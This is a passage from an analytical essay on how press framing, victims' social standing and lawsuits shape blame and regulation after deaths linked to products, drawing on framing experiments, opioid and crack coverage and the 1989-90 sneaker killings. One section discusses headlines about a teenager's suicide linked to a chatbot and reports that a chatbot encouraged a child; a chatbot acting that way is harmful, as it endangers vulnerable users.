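McCann and Haltom (2004), in *Framing the Food Fights*, found a similar hostility in 111 newspaper articles about lawsuits that blamed fast-food companies for obesity. The articles split blame fairly evenly, blaming consumers 315 times and companies 284 times, but they described plaintiffs and consumers much more negatively than companies. Coders added a point for each flattering description and subtracted one for each unflattering description, with more points for strong language or a prominent position. Plaintiffs and consumers had a net score of −657, compared with −137 for the companies. The plaintiffs' lawyers scored −192 and the companies' lawyers −1. The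 results were preliminary, and the coders counted even "overweight" as negative, although the word is hard to avoid when reporting on an obesity lawsuit, but this cannot explain the lawyers' scores.

These cases show that journalists do not simply adopt a plaintiff's frame, but are weaker evidence that journalists create their own. Haltom and McCann attributed the distortion partly to reporters who skimped on evidence and science, and partly to a skilled publicity campaign by corporate and insurance interests that wanted to limit awards. Lawyers' associations had chosen to lobby lawmakers quietly instead of arguing in public. In the coffee case, one organised campaign may therefore have beaten another.

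### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why some proposals become law while equally good ones do not. He described three largely separate streams: problems that officials have noticed, proposals that specialists have been working on, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Occasionally the three come together and a policy window opens, often after a crisis or a change of government. It may close quickly, so people who have invested time or money in a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, try to attach it to the problem of the moment while the window is open.

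News of a death can help create a chance to change policy, but on this view the outcome depends heavily on who has a proposal ready. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and far more of them considered interest groups important than considered the media important.

Bereaved parents can be unusually effective campaigners. Politicians find it hard to refuse them a meeting, they can testify about what happened, and many keep campaigning long after reporters have moved on. They also often have a legal right to sue. But they differ in whom they blame. A mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a driver killed her daughter, and the group campaigned mainly against drunk drivers. Many of the parents who campaign about social media want to change the companies.

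State attorneys general are officials, so reporters treat them as credible, and they can sue on behalf of the public without having to defend one victim's choices. Most are also elected and have their own reasons to want publicity. Their case against Meta was to be the first of the federal social media cases to reach trial, in August 2026, and Meta put their demands at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). That same month, a judge in a separate case ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health and was still considering whether to order changes to its platforms, The Next Web reported. Such an order would regulate the company even if no legislature acted.

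Industry lobbies try to block regulation when it becomes politically possible, or to get a different law passed instead. In 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson agreed with federal and local officials to design safer guns and police their distribution. The National Rifle Association organised attacks on the company, which then backed out. In 2005 Congress blocked many lawsuits against gun companies, though they could still be liable for defective products. At least 26 states have also barred obesity lawsuits against food companies, according to Law Street Media.

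The gun law is hard to reconcile with the view that press framing decides where blame and regulation land. Excluding frames about government, 78 percent of the frames Haltom and McCann counted were unfavourable to gun companies, but Congress still protected the companies. The obesity laws are less informative, because press coverage, public opinion and the lobby all favoured the same side.

### The case for the press

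People who credit the press can point to coverage that came before the lawsuits. The journalist Eric Schlosser published *Fast Food Nation*, a book critical of the fast-food industry, in 2001, and the prominent obesity lawsuits followed in 2002 and 2003. McCann and Haltom credited the book with focusing public attention on the subject. The Wall Street Journal published Meta's internal research on teenagers in 2021, before most of the social media lawsuits. The reporters depended on a former employee who had a purpose in providing the documents, but they didn't need a court order to make the research public.

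Editors also choose among lawsuits. More than 3,000 are pending in the federal social media litigation alone, and most readers will hear about very few of the plaintiffs. Some lawyers sue partly for the publicity. McCann and Haltom considered publicity the most promising short-term use of the obesity suits, which were unlikely to win large damages. This strategy suggests that coverage has some influence of its own.

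A complaint also doesn't determine how reporters will write about it. Caesar Barber, an overweight man from New York, sued McDonald's and other chains in 2002 for failing to disclose what was in their food. Many journalists wrote jokes instead of writing about the missing information, under headlines such as "Whopper of a Lawsuit". On McCann and Haltom's scale, Barber's net score was −147 and the companies' was −46. When a group of Hindu vegetarians sued McDonald's over undisclosed beef in its French fries, the scores were nearly equal, at −40 for the plaintiffs and −41 for the company.

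The comparison is based on only 27 articles. McDonald's had also apologised to the vegetarians and paid a settlement, which made their claim hard to mock. Still, both lawsuits accused the company of misleading its customers. McCann and Haltom thought that the vegetarians' religious principles had protected them, and that reporters had seen Barber, a Black working-class man, partly through stereotypes of race and class.

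## The view that the standing of the victims decides

If McCann and Haltom were right about Caesar Barber, some reporters had made up their minds about him before they read his complaint. People who think social standing decides where blame lands would say the same of most deaths linked to a product. In their view, reporters frame a death only after the victim's race, class and age have influenced whether they cover it, how much they find out about the victim, and whether they look for somebody else to blame.

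Suppose a girl from a prosperous suburb dies. Reporters talk to her parents and teachers, and readers learn that she played the cello and wanted to be a vet. These details make it hard to blame her, so readers want to know who else was responsible. When a young man dies in a neighbourhood that editors associate with crime, the paper may print three lines from the police that don't mention his parents or his plans, and few readers will wonder whether a company played a part. Lawyers and politicians may widen the gap, since lawyers want plaintiffs jurors will like and politicians want to name bills after children voters pity. If this is right, press frames and lawsuits both follow from the victim's standing, and neither explains much by itself.

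### The ideal victim

In *Ideal Victim* (1986), the criminologist Nils Christie described the kind of victim who gets the most sympathy. In some cultures she is an old woman walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister, when a big man hits her on the head, takes her purse and spends the money on drugs. A young man hit by an acquaintance in a bar would get less sympathy, even if his injuries were worse. "Ideal" refers only to how other people react. Christie thought that most real victims and offenders were ordinary people.

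The University of Law lists five characteristics of Christie's ideal victim, which apply very differently to three young people.

| Characteristic | A teenager killed for his shoes | The teenager who robbed him | A child who dies by suicide at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim is weak | Partly: he is young, but some readers will think he could have fought back | No | Yes |
| The victim was doing something respectable | Yes, if he was walking home from school | No | Usually |
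| Nobody could blame the victim for being there | Depends on the street and the hour | No | Yes |
| The offender was big and bad | Yes, the robber | Only if someone accuses a shoe company | Only if someone accuses a bully or a company |
| The offender was a stranger | Sometimes | A company would be | A company would be, but a bully might not |

Race and class mainly affect the first three rows. Depending on the race and class of a boy on a street corner, readers may think he is waiting for a bus or looking for trouble. Critics who saw racism in the sneaker coverage were making this kind of argument. The robber could claim that advertising and poverty had made him a victim too, but he would have trouble making an advertiser look worse than himself.

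The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the view that race and class decide where blame lands. A murder has an obvious offender, but a child's suicide often doesn't, and a story that accuses a company supplies one. We should therefore expect more blame on the product after a suicide than after a murder, even if the two children were of the same race and class.

Christie also thought that people need power and visibility before others accept them as victims. A dead child has neither, so that acceptance depends largely on whether the parents can get the attention of a reporter or a lawyer.

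### Moral panic

Standing also affects whom people fear. In his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the British reaction to seaside disturbances by two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Garland's *On the concept of moral panic* (2008) explains that in a moral panic, the mass media present a person, group or condition in stereotyped form as a threat to society's values. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and experts offer solutions. The alarm then fades, though new laws sometimes remain. Cohen called the supposed culprits folk devils.

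Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later turned the idea into five criteria:

- Concern: some reported conduct or event makes people anxious.
- Hostility: people treat the supposed culprits as folk devils.
- Consensus: the condemnation is broad and fairly united.
- Disproportion: people exaggerate the conduct or the threat it poses.
- Volatility: the alarm starts suddenly and can end just as quickly.

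Disproportion causes the most trouble, because nobody can call a reaction excessive without some measure of the real harm. Some critics have said that fear and harm cannot be compared. Goode, in *moral panics and disproportionality* (2008), replied that the same critics had called the alarm over LSD in the 1960s a proportionate response, which is itself a comparison. He preferred to compare one harm with another. In the late 1980s, Americans were alarmed about "crack babies", although the claim that crack did them unique and permanent damage turned out to be false. Alcohol does cause permanent damage to some babies, but drinking in pregnancy prompted far less outcry.

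This method works better for old harms than for new ones, because nobody can yet count the deaths that a two-year-old product will cause. Garland noted that disputes about proportion often concern a potential threat as well as actual conduct.

It also matters whether people fear a group or a product. Goode found it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and contrasted drug scares with stories about botulism or bird flu, which have no moral dimension. One sign is what would calm people down, since those who would be satisfied by a safer design probably fear the product, and those who would accept nothing less than arrests probably fear a group. Drug scares usually involve both fears, because a drug is a product and its dealers are easily cast as folk devils. Garland warned against separating the two too sharply, because fears about health often turn into judgements on how other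 people live.

### Crack and prescription opioids

The American reactions to crack and to prescription opioids are the best-known evidence that the victims' standing matters. In the 1980s, the press associated crack, a smokable form of cocaine, with Black city neighbourhoods. Later coverage of prescription opioids, painkillers such as OxyContin, portrayed the typical user as a white person living in a suburb or small town.

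In *The War on Drugs That Wasn't* (2016), Netherland and Hansen compared press coverage of the painkillers with coverage of heroin, not crack. They examined 100 articles, 25 on each drug from 2001 and 25 on each from 2011. Reporters seldom stated a user's race, so the researchers inferred it from surnames, descriptions and the make-up of the neighbourhood.

They found no stories about overdose deaths in Black or Latino communities. Drug stories from those communities were mostly short arrest reports, including one that gave the names and addresses of 14 men arrested in and around St. Louis. Articles about white users explained how the addiction had started, such as with a parent's pills or a prescription after surgery. None of these articles suggested imprisoning people for using or possessing drugs. A Black woman told the Denver Post in 2001 that "it's a white problem now" and that the camera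 crew would not have come otherwise.

These findings support the strongest part of the view, that the victims' standing affects whether the press covers a death at all. But heroin is illegal and the painkillers were legal medicines, so race was not the only difference between the two sets of articles.

Shachar, Wise and colleagues, in *Criminal Justice or Public Health* (2019), directly compared newspaper articles about crack from 1988–89 with articles about opioids from 2016–17 by counting the words used. The crack articles favoured criminal justice language, and the opioid articles favoured medical language. According to Public Health Post's *War on Words*, "police" was the third most common word in the crack coverage, and four of the top ten words concerned criminal justice, compared with none of the top ten in the opioid coverage.

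Even so, opioid coverage is often punitive. *The overdose epidemic* cites a study of major American newspapers in which more than 60 percent of opioid stories reported on prosecution, enforcement or harsher penalties, and only 4 percent focused solely on harm reduction.

The amount of attention differed even more than the language. Kim, Morgan and Nyhan, in *Treatment Versus Punishment* (2021), counted 417 front-page New York Times stories mentioning crack in 1989–90 and 68 mentioning opioids in 2017–18. In 1989, 64 percent of Americans called drugs the country's most important problem, compared with 2 percent in December 2018. Yet overdoses from all drugs killed about 8,000 people a year at the height of the war on crack, and more than 70,000 in 2017.

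The front-page figures are rough because Kim and colleagues searched for the word "crack", which would also find stories about crack troops and cracks in walls. Their search for "opioid" would miss stories that mentioned only heroin or painkillers. Overdose counts also leave out the murders that accompanied the crack trade. Even so, the difference in deaths is so large that, by Goode's method, either the public reaction to crack looks disproportionate or the reaction to opioids looks far too small.

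### What legislators punished

Congress responded to crack mainly by punishing people. A 1986 law treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder cocaine when setting minimum sentences for distribution. Under a 1988 law, possessing five grams of crack carried at least five years in prison, while the same amount of powder carried at most one, according to *Racial Bias in the US Opioid Epidemic*. At a Senate hearing decades later, a senator who had voted for the 1986 law called it a response to "a nation in panic".

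The death of Len Bias, which set off the panic, does not fit a simple account of standing. Bias was a Black college basketball star about to turn professional, and the country mourned him. He had taken powder cocaine, according to the R Street Institute's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*, but the harshest sentences went to people caught with crack. Sympathy for a victim can therefore produce a very punitive law if legislators have somebody unpopular to punish. In testimony summarised by the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Michael Javen Fortner argued that the law responded to a serious problem in Black communities, whose leaders had demanded action. If so, some of its supporters were thinking of Black victims.

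Officials targeted the supply of prescription opioids. States set up databases to monitor prescriptions, and police and regulators closed "pill mills", clinics that prescribed the drugs freely. Prosecutors charged some doctors, one of them with murder. Netherland and Hansen thought doctors became the target because reporters considered white users blameless and drug companies had too much political influence to pursue. Many of the doctors the press vilified were foreign-born people of colour, which suggests that the standing of the accused matters as well as the victim's.

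Congress also introduced more bills on treatment. Kim and colleagues matched drug bills in the House of Representatives from 1983 to 2016 with drug deaths in each member's district. Members were more likely to sponsor treatment bills after opioid deaths than after cocaine deaths, and after white deaths than after Black ones. Drug deaths were not significantly related to bills to increase punishment. Since white Americans accounted for most opioid deaths in this period, the results for race and drug type partly overlap.

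Gottschalk, in *The Opioid Crisis* (2022), disputes the idea that white victims led to gentler policy. By 2010, white Americans were dying of opioid overdoses at about three times the rate of Black and Hispanic Americans, but treatment bills did not outnumber punitive ones until the mid-2010s, when the racial gap was closing. Between 2011 and 2020, 39 states increased penalties for offences involving fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that had spread through the illegal supply. From 2000 to 2019, the number of white people in state prisons for drug offences rose by 10 percent, while the number of Black people fell by 66 percent.

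White victims may have received more sympathy, but that was not enough to make Congress regulate the opioid manufacturers. In 2016, Congress passed a law that made it almost impossible for the Drug Enforcement Administration to freeze suspicious opioid shipments. The law's leading supporter represented a district with many white communities that the drugs had badly damaged.

### A company to blame

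Crack and prescription opioids also differed in who supplied them. Purdue Pharma made OxyContin, advertised it and kept records that a court could order it to hand over. Prescriptions for the drug rose from 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, according to *Telling the story of the opioid crisis*. Crack had no such manufacturer, so a lawyer for a dead user's family had no company to sue and no internal emails to show a reporter, however sympathetic the family was.

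This makes the comparison much weaker as evidence about standing. The two explanations are also hard to separate because one may have contributed to the other. Gottschalk reports that drug companies aimed their marketing at white people in suburbs and rural areas partly to avoid the stigma attached to drugs sold in cities. If so, the patients' race helped the companies build their market, and the size of that market later made the companies an obvious target.

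Methamphetamine offers a partial test, because the press associated it with white users but no large company sold it for recreational use. Gottschalk notes that Shachar and colleagues found that coverage from 1992–93 heavily emphasized criminal justice. This suggests that being white did little to soften coverage of people who used an illegal drug, although many were also poor. Heroin fits neither explanation well. In 1988–89 the press associated it with Black users and it had no corporate maker, but the coverage used the language of public health as well as law enforcement.

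### When "moral panic" dismisses a real harm

People who call a reaction a moral panic can be wrong about the harm. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that fears about child pornography on the internet were exaggerated. He found so much of it that he tried to raise the alarm himself. Garland describes denial as the opposite error to moral panic, in which people react too little to something serious.

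The term is useful to any company whose product has been linked to a death, because it directs attention to the people complaining. It can describe the coverage accurately and still mislead readers about the product. A product may kill some children even if reporters exaggerate how often it does, and a safer design might still be worth having.

### Telling the explanations apart

Tanika Raychaudhuri and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the race of the person in a news story, as Raychaudhuri explained to Grossmann in *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy* (2024). They showed white Americans an invented story about a man who became addicted after a doctor prescribed opioids for a back injury. Compared with seeing no story, this sympathetic account raised support for treatment by 21 percentage points when it featured white users and by 13 when it featured Black users.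 Race clearly mattered, as it did in some of Iyengar's experiments, but the story had a considerable effect in both cases. Outside experiments, the bigger obstacle for Black users may be that reporters seldom write such stories about them.

Researchers can also follow one country's coverage as the source of a drug changes. *Reporting on the opioid crisis (2000–2018)* did this for a Canadian newspaper, The Globe and Mail. From 2007 to 2012 its articles blamed doctors, drug companies and gaps in health care, but after 2012 the blame shifted towards the illegal supply. We would expect this shift if reporters blame whoever is supplying the drug. To rule out the victims' standing as the explanation, we would also need to know whether the newspaper's reporters had changed their idea of a typical victim.

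The best test of this view would be a case in which a large, well-known company made the product and most of the victims were poor and Black. The view would look weaker if reporters and legislators still pursued the company, and much stronger if they blamed the young people involved. The sneaker killings come close, although the shoes themselves injured nobody.

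## Do frames change whom audiences blame?

If press frames determine whom people blame, readers of two accounts of the same death should blame different parties. The rival views don't depend on this effect. A court can order a company to pay damages whatever newspaper readers think, and if the victims' standing matters most, readers should care more about who died than about how the story was framed. Researchers can test for the effect by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a story and asking them who was at fault.

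### Episodic and thematic frames

Most of these experiments use Iyengar's distinction between episodic and thematic frames. An *episodic frame* builds a story around one event or person, such as a family that has lost its home. A *thematic frame* builds it around trends, conditions and context, such as a national rise in evictions, and often includes statistics or expert comment. Temmann and colleagues note that episodic stories are easier to produce because the reporter doesn't have to interpret statistics or work out social causes.

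Many reports are both episodic and thematic. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, observed that a man who loses his job rarely makes the news unless he illustrates a wider problem, so a report about him nearly always mentions national unemployment too. Researchers therefore tend to call a story episodic if it features a particular case at all. By this test, all three leads about the boy on the scooter are episodic, although one blames the boy, one the council and one the rental company.

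### Iyengar's television experiments

For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, Iyengar had people from Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes drawn from real television news about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. In the poverty experiments, some viewers saw a person or family in economic hardship, while others saw reports from which Iyengar had removed all footage of individual poor people.

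Viewers who saw a report about a particular poor person tended to blame that person for being poor, according to *The News Media's Influence* (2006), a law review article on crime coverage. Those who saw reports about the growing number of poor Americans, or about national food emergencies, tended to blame society. Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, reported that people spontaneously named causes for complicated issues, and that the causes they named affected how they rated the president's performance.

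This result surprised journalists and politicians, who had assumed the reverse. President Ronald Reagan once complained that the networks kept interviewing "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, evidently expecting viewers to blame the White House. If Iyengar was right, viewers were more likely to blame the man who had lost his job. Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, extended the argument to terrorism and concluded that television's reliance on single cases directs attention to private actors rather than government, which makes elected officials less accountable.

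For crime, the private actor is usually the offender. *The News Media's Influence* links episodic crime stories to support for harsher punishment, because people who attribute crime to offenders' characters rather than their circumstances are more likely to favour severe sentences. This link is indirect because it combines findings about how news affects people's explanations of crime with separate findings about which opinions accompany those explanations. People who already favoured severe sentences may simply prefer explanations based on character.

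The original results also varied widely across issues, according to Ostfeld and Mutz. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, note that the results for crime, poverty and unemployment went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. Iyengar, however, called the influence of framing significant in his own 1987 summary. Given this disagreement, the poverty finding is better treated as a plausible lead than as an established effect.

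The person on the screen mattered too. After watching stories about an unemployed white man, viewers were less likely to hold individuals responsible for national poverty, although episodic stories are expected to make them more likely to do so. Ostfeld and Mutz take this as a sign that the effect depends on how much the viewer and the victim have in common.

A later experiment by Nicholas Valentino, described in *The News Media's Influence*, isolated race more carefully. Valentino showed Los Angeles residents a newscast with a report on the arrest of suspected gang members, and digitally altered a five-second mug shot to make the suspects appear white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Viewers who saw no crime story rated Bill Clinton well above his Republican opponent, Bob Dole. A crime story with white suspects or no mug shot cut Clinton's lead by more than a quarter, and one with minority suspects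 cut it in half. The experiment measured feelings about politicians, not blame for crime, but it shows that changing the suspects' apparent race can change the political effect of an otherwise identical report.

Iyengar's stories were less tightly controlled. They came from actual broadcasts, so a report on one jobless man differed from a report on unemployment in its language, pictures and much of its information, as well as in featuring a particular person. Iyengar's evidence that blame affects policy opinions was mainly correlational.

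### Later tests

In February 2009, Ostfeld and Mutz gave a nationally representative sample of 742 white American adults a news story about proposals to deport immigrants who had entered the country illegally. One version mentioned "the Lina family", and the other described the same people as a crowd. They tried to keep everything else the same between these two versions. Separately, they varied how similar to the readers the immigrants seemed. Some readers saw a photograph of light-skinned people and read that they were eating onion rings and buffalo wings at Roy's Diner. Others saw dark-skinned people in the same clothes and poses, and read about spicy goat meat and conversation in a foreign language.

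Readers then said how much they blamed the immigrants for their own predicament, as opposed to governments or circumstances outside the immigrants' control. They blamed the immigrants less when the story named a family, whether or not the family resembled them. The difference was small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but it contradicts the idea that describing a problem through individuals makes audiences blame those individuals. Similarity affected how much readers liked the immigrants, and those who read about a named family supported more open immigration if the family resembled them.

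Work by Gross (2008) on criminal sentencing had similar results. According to Ostfeld and Mutz's summary, stories about identified people made audiences feel closer to them, and audiences who felt closer favoured less punitive policies. Similarly, people who read about one hungry person in Africa were less inclined to hold individuals responsible for hunger than people who read about the problem in general.

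Springer and Harwood's result was closer to Iyengar's. They had American students read one of three versions of an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the public pension programme, or, as a control, an article about personality genes in bees. In one version, the argument came from a 73-year-old chief executive who was retiring by choice. In another, it came from a 65-year-old whose memory problems were forcing him to retire. The third relied on statistics. The table gives the average answers of the 197 students in the analysis, on scales from 1 to 5.

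| Article | Support for Social Security | Responsibility of older people for financing their retirement | Responsibility of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 3.58 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Man with memory problems | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.43 |
| Statistics | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Bees | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.39 |

Both personal stories reduced support for the programme compared with the statistics. Only the chief executive's story had a clear effect on whom students held responsible, and beliefs about individual responsibility accounted for only about 24 percent of that story's effect on support. Students who read it put only slightly more responsibility on individuals than students who had read nothing about pensions, so much of the gap between the story and the statistics comes from the statistical article, which led students to hold individuals less responsible. The pensioners were also arguing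 against their own interests, which probably made them persuasive for reasons that had little to do with blame.

Outside the laboratory, *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) linked a large analysis of Dutch news about the 2009 to 2015 economic crisis to a panel survey of 3,270 people. Contrary to Iyengar's prediction, episodic news made people less likely to hold individual citizens responsible, and thematic news made no difference. As Iyengar predicted, episodic news reduced the responsibility people assigned to politicians and thematic news increased it, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

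Health research is equally mixed. Of the 12 experiments that Temmann and colleagues reviewed, six measured whom people held responsible. Two had results consistent with Iyengar's. In one on obesity, an article about social causes made readers more likely to blame society, but an article about individual causes changed nothing. Another, covering obesity, diabetes, immigrant health and smoking, found no significant effect on blame. In an experiment by Major (2018), people who read about an individual with depression assigned more of the cause to society, not less.

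The effects on policy support were more consistent. Societal information in health stories increased support for government measures, and two experiments found that a story about one obese child reduced that support. In another experiment, attributing diabetes to people's own choices increased negative stereotypes of those who had it, while attributing it to genes or social conditions increased support for research spending. This fits the distinction between causal and treatment responsibility. Coverage could influence what people want the government to do without much changing whom they blame, so the weak results on blame do not rule out an influence on regulation.

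These studies do not support a general rule that stories about one person make audiences blame that person. Temmann and colleagues suggest one reason for the confusion. Eight of the 68 studies in their review equated episodic stories with blame on individuals and thematic stories with blame on society, and only one defined story type and blame separately. Major's story was episodic, about a single patient, but it also presented a societal remedy, insurance, so it is not surprising that readers thought about society.

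### An organisation or its members

The way a reporter describes the accused might affect who gets the blame, even if the number of people in the story doesn't settle it. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the American government hired Tribute Contracting to supply 30 million meals. By the time 18.5 million were due, the company had delivered 50,000. Its owner, Tiffany Brown, was also its only employee, and journalists used her name and the company's interchangeably. Tang, Koval and colleagues begin *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members* with this case and ask whether naming the company or the person affects how harshly people judge.

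Participants in seven experiments read about the same group, described either as an organisation made up of its members or as the members who made up the organisation. In the first, participants read about "Keller's Market", a catering company with three owners, or about "Pauline, Trevor and Jan", the caterers who owned Keller's Market. They then rated how responsible the caterers were for a bad outcome, from 1 to 7. The first three experiments gave these results.

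| What went wrong | Described as an organisation | Described as its members | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caterer used processed ingredients and mishandled an order | 6.14 | 5.65 | 0.43 |
| A delivery business charged for services its customers had not signed up for | 6.08 | 4.59 | 1.08 |
| A caterer's food made customers ill | 5.17 | 4.83 | 0.24 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived control. People see an organisation as able to direct its staff and prevent mistakes, and see the staff as having less power over the outcome. In the first experiment, the wording made no significant difference when the outcome was a good one, such as compliments on organic ingredients.

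The largest gap, for the delivery business, may be partly an artefact. All participants saw a staff chart and read that Taylor and Amy usually directed the company while the others handled customer service and deliveries. The members group then read about "Taylor, Amy, and the others", and may have hesitated to blame the others for a billing policy that Taylor and Amy had probably chosen. Such hesitation would still be a reaction to perceived control, but readers of ordinary news seldom see such a chart.

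The illness experiment tested the explanation more directly. Some participants also learned that the caterer had complete control over food quality and had deliberately skipped a safety certificate to save money. Among them, it no longer mattered whether the caterer was identified by the company's name, "Bon Vivant", or by the names of its three owners (5.21 and 5.31). This result needs repeating because the statistics are somewhat puzzling. They imply about 750 responses, but the analysis included only 377 people.

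One of the remaining experiments used a real case, in which poultry from Foster Farms gave people salmonella, and found that the wording had less effect on participants who believed strongly in free will. Another found the effect for both businesses and non-profit organisations. In the last two, participants who thought the accused had more control also wanted more punishment.

### "The chatbot did it" and "the company did it"

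A reporter writing about a suicide linked to a chatbot has a similar choice. The headline about Sewell Setzer's death that began "AI chatbot prompted" made the software the grammatical subject. The same facts would support a headline saying a company had released a chatbot without adequate safeguards.

The experiments by Tang and colleagues apply to this choice only by analogy, because Keller's Market and its three owners are the same people described in two ways, whereas a chatbot is a company's product. But if perceived control is what matters, the effect of each headline depends on who readers think could have prevented the death. A headline about a company's decision presents people who could have decided otherwise, while one about what a chatbot said might leave the company in the background, as if its product had acted alone.

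It might also have the opposite effect. Readers know that a chatbot cannot pay damages or redesign itself, and they may see it as similar to an employee whose employer is responsible for its misconduct. They would then blame the maker for reports that a chatbot had encouraged a child, even if the maker wasn't named until the fifth paragraph. We cannot tell from experiments about caterers which reaction is more common.

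The findings do suggest that wording matters least when there is evidence of knowing wrongdoing. Once participants learned that the caterer had knowingly saved money at the customers' expense, the researchers' choice of words made no difference. In a chatbot case, a lawyer with internal company documents proving that executives ignored a warning could have less reason to worry about the subject of the headline.

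### Why stories about one death can blame a company

Many reports about a single teenager's suicide now blame the company or its product. These stories are highly episodic, so on a simple reading of Iyengar they should lead readers to blame the teenager or the parents and should protect the company.

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "individual". Iyengar's 1996 article contrasted private actors with governmental ones, and a company is a private actor. A reader who blames OpenAI for a death without wondering why no law prevented it has reacted much as Iyengar predicted. This explanation is limited, because most of the chatbot articles in Hudon's study also included calls for regulation.

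Whom audiences blame probably also depends on whom or what the story presents as the agent, meaning the person or thing whose action caused the harm. A television report on a poor family often shows viewers nobody to blame but the family. A report on a robbery is just as episodic, but it gives viewers somebody else to blame. *Prime Suspects*, a paper on local television news by Gilliam and Iyengar, notes that crime stories often feature "a central causal agent, namely, the suspected perpetrator". A story about a lawsuit over a chatbot has the same roles, with the teenager as the victim and the company as the suspect. Advocates who turn an accident into a causal story, in Stone's sense, are assigning someone the role of suspect.

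Several findings fit this explanation. Ostfeld and Mutz cite experiments in which people were more punitive towards one identified wrongdoer than towards an abstract group, and more generous when they heard about one identified victim. A story that names both a dead child and a company could produce both reactions. Tang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see organisations as able to act but not to suffer, so a company is easier to see as a culprit than as a victim. They also cite a 2016 study by Niemi and Young, in which people blamed the victim of an attack more when the sentence describing it was in the passive voice, with the victim as the subject and the attacker at the end.

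Other findings don't fit so well. In Iyengar's experiments, viewers stopped blaming individuals for poverty when the story showed an unemployed white man, even without a villain. Both versions of the Lina family's story had the same lobbyists and military dictatorship and differed only in the name, yet readers blamed the immigrants less when they had a name. Sympathy for an identified person can therefore reduce blame even when the story's agents stay the same. This gives some support to the view that the victims' standing matters, although in the Lina experiment similarity affected liking and policy opinions more clearly than it affected blame.

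The two influences may work together. Sympathy makes readers reluctant to blame the dead teenager, and the other agents in the story determine whom they can blame instead. A direct test would keep the death and the victim the same and change only the agent. One group would read about what the parents failed to notice, another about what the chatbot wrote, and a third about what the company decided. None of the experiments described here did this, so the explanation remains an inference from studies of other subjects.

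### One story, measured once

Participants in these experiments typically read or watch something and answer questions soon afterwards. A newspaper reader may read 30 reports about chatbots over a year, some contradictory, and forget most of them. Repetition could strengthen a small effect, or conflicting reports could cancel it out.

The effects of a news story can outlast the experiment. According to *The News Media's Influence*, Iyengar and the political scientist Donald Kinder found that a week after watching a single story about unemployment, people were still more likely to name it among the country's most important problems. This is an agenda-setting effect, and it doesn't show that viewers continued to blame the same party.

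The participants also paid more attention than most readers do. Springer and Harwood excluded 16 students who could not correctly answer two simple questions about the article they had just read. This is sensible when testing an argument, but newspaper audiences include people who skim. Tang and colleagues used mostly fictional organisations in their experiments, so participants had no earlier opinion of them, whereas most people reading about Meta or OpenAI already have one. Prior beliefs may also explain many of the weak results in health research. Some researchers suspected that Western audiences already hold individuals responsible and that one article was not enough to change their minds, but Temmann and colleagues found that none of the 12 experiments had explicitly measured participants' prior beliefs.

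The Dutch panel comes closer to how people normally follow the news, since it covered real reports about a crisis that respondents were living through. But it lacked the main advantage of an experiment, random assignment. People choose their own news, and those who prefer stories about struggling families may differ from other citizens in ways that a survey does not record. Boukes followed the same people over time, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

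## Sneaker killings: the product was named and the students were regulated

The Air Jordans on the cover of Sports Illustrated in May 1990 made it clear which product Rick Telander's article "Senseless" was about, but the article was much less definite about who was at fault. The summary in the table of contents described the clothes as "favored by drug dealers" just before it asked who was to blame, so readers had one suspect before they turned to the story.

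### Telander's suspects

The attackers were the most obvious suspects. In May 1989 James David Martin, 17, led Michael Eugene Thomas, 15, into the woods near their Maryland high school, strangled him and took his two-week-old Air Jordans. Complex's *Your Sneakers or Your Life* (2015), which revisited an article from 25 years earlier, called the killing the "leadoff single" of the subject. In April 1989 Demetrick Walker, also 17, shot 16-year-old Johnny Bates dead in Houston for refusing to hand over his Air Jordans, according to Bleacher Report.

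Telander also wrote about drug money and the shops that took it. Wally Grigo owned three sportswear shops in and around New Haven, Connecticut. In August 1989 he put a sign in his window telling drug dealers to spend their money elsewhere, which he estimated cost him $2,000 a week in sales, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Grigo also supplied some of the most damaging evidence against the manufacturers. He told Complex that their sales representatives would show him the latest products and then bring out a sweatshirt they recommended "for your drug dealers". If he remembered this correctly, some people in the industry knew who was buying and designed their sales pitch accordingly. In Stone's terms, that brings the companies' role closer to an intentional cause. But Grigo was describing remarks by unnamed salesmen, which a company could easily disown. Nobody had internal documents of the kind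 that later damaged the tobacco companies.

Telander asked Michael Jordan whether he took any responsibility. Jordan came close to tears, WBUR reported, and said that when children are killing each other "you have to reevaluate things". He kept endorsing the shoes. "I'm not sure he ever cared," Telander told Complex in 2015.

The broadest accusation was against American society, which Telander said had "created an underclass that is slipping into economic and moral oblivion" (quoted in Vice's *A New Documentary About Jordans Traces the Complicated Rise of Sneaker Culture*). Telander also asked whether the shoe industry should have to meet a higher standard than the junk food industry, and wrote that "we are talking about something bigger than shoes here".

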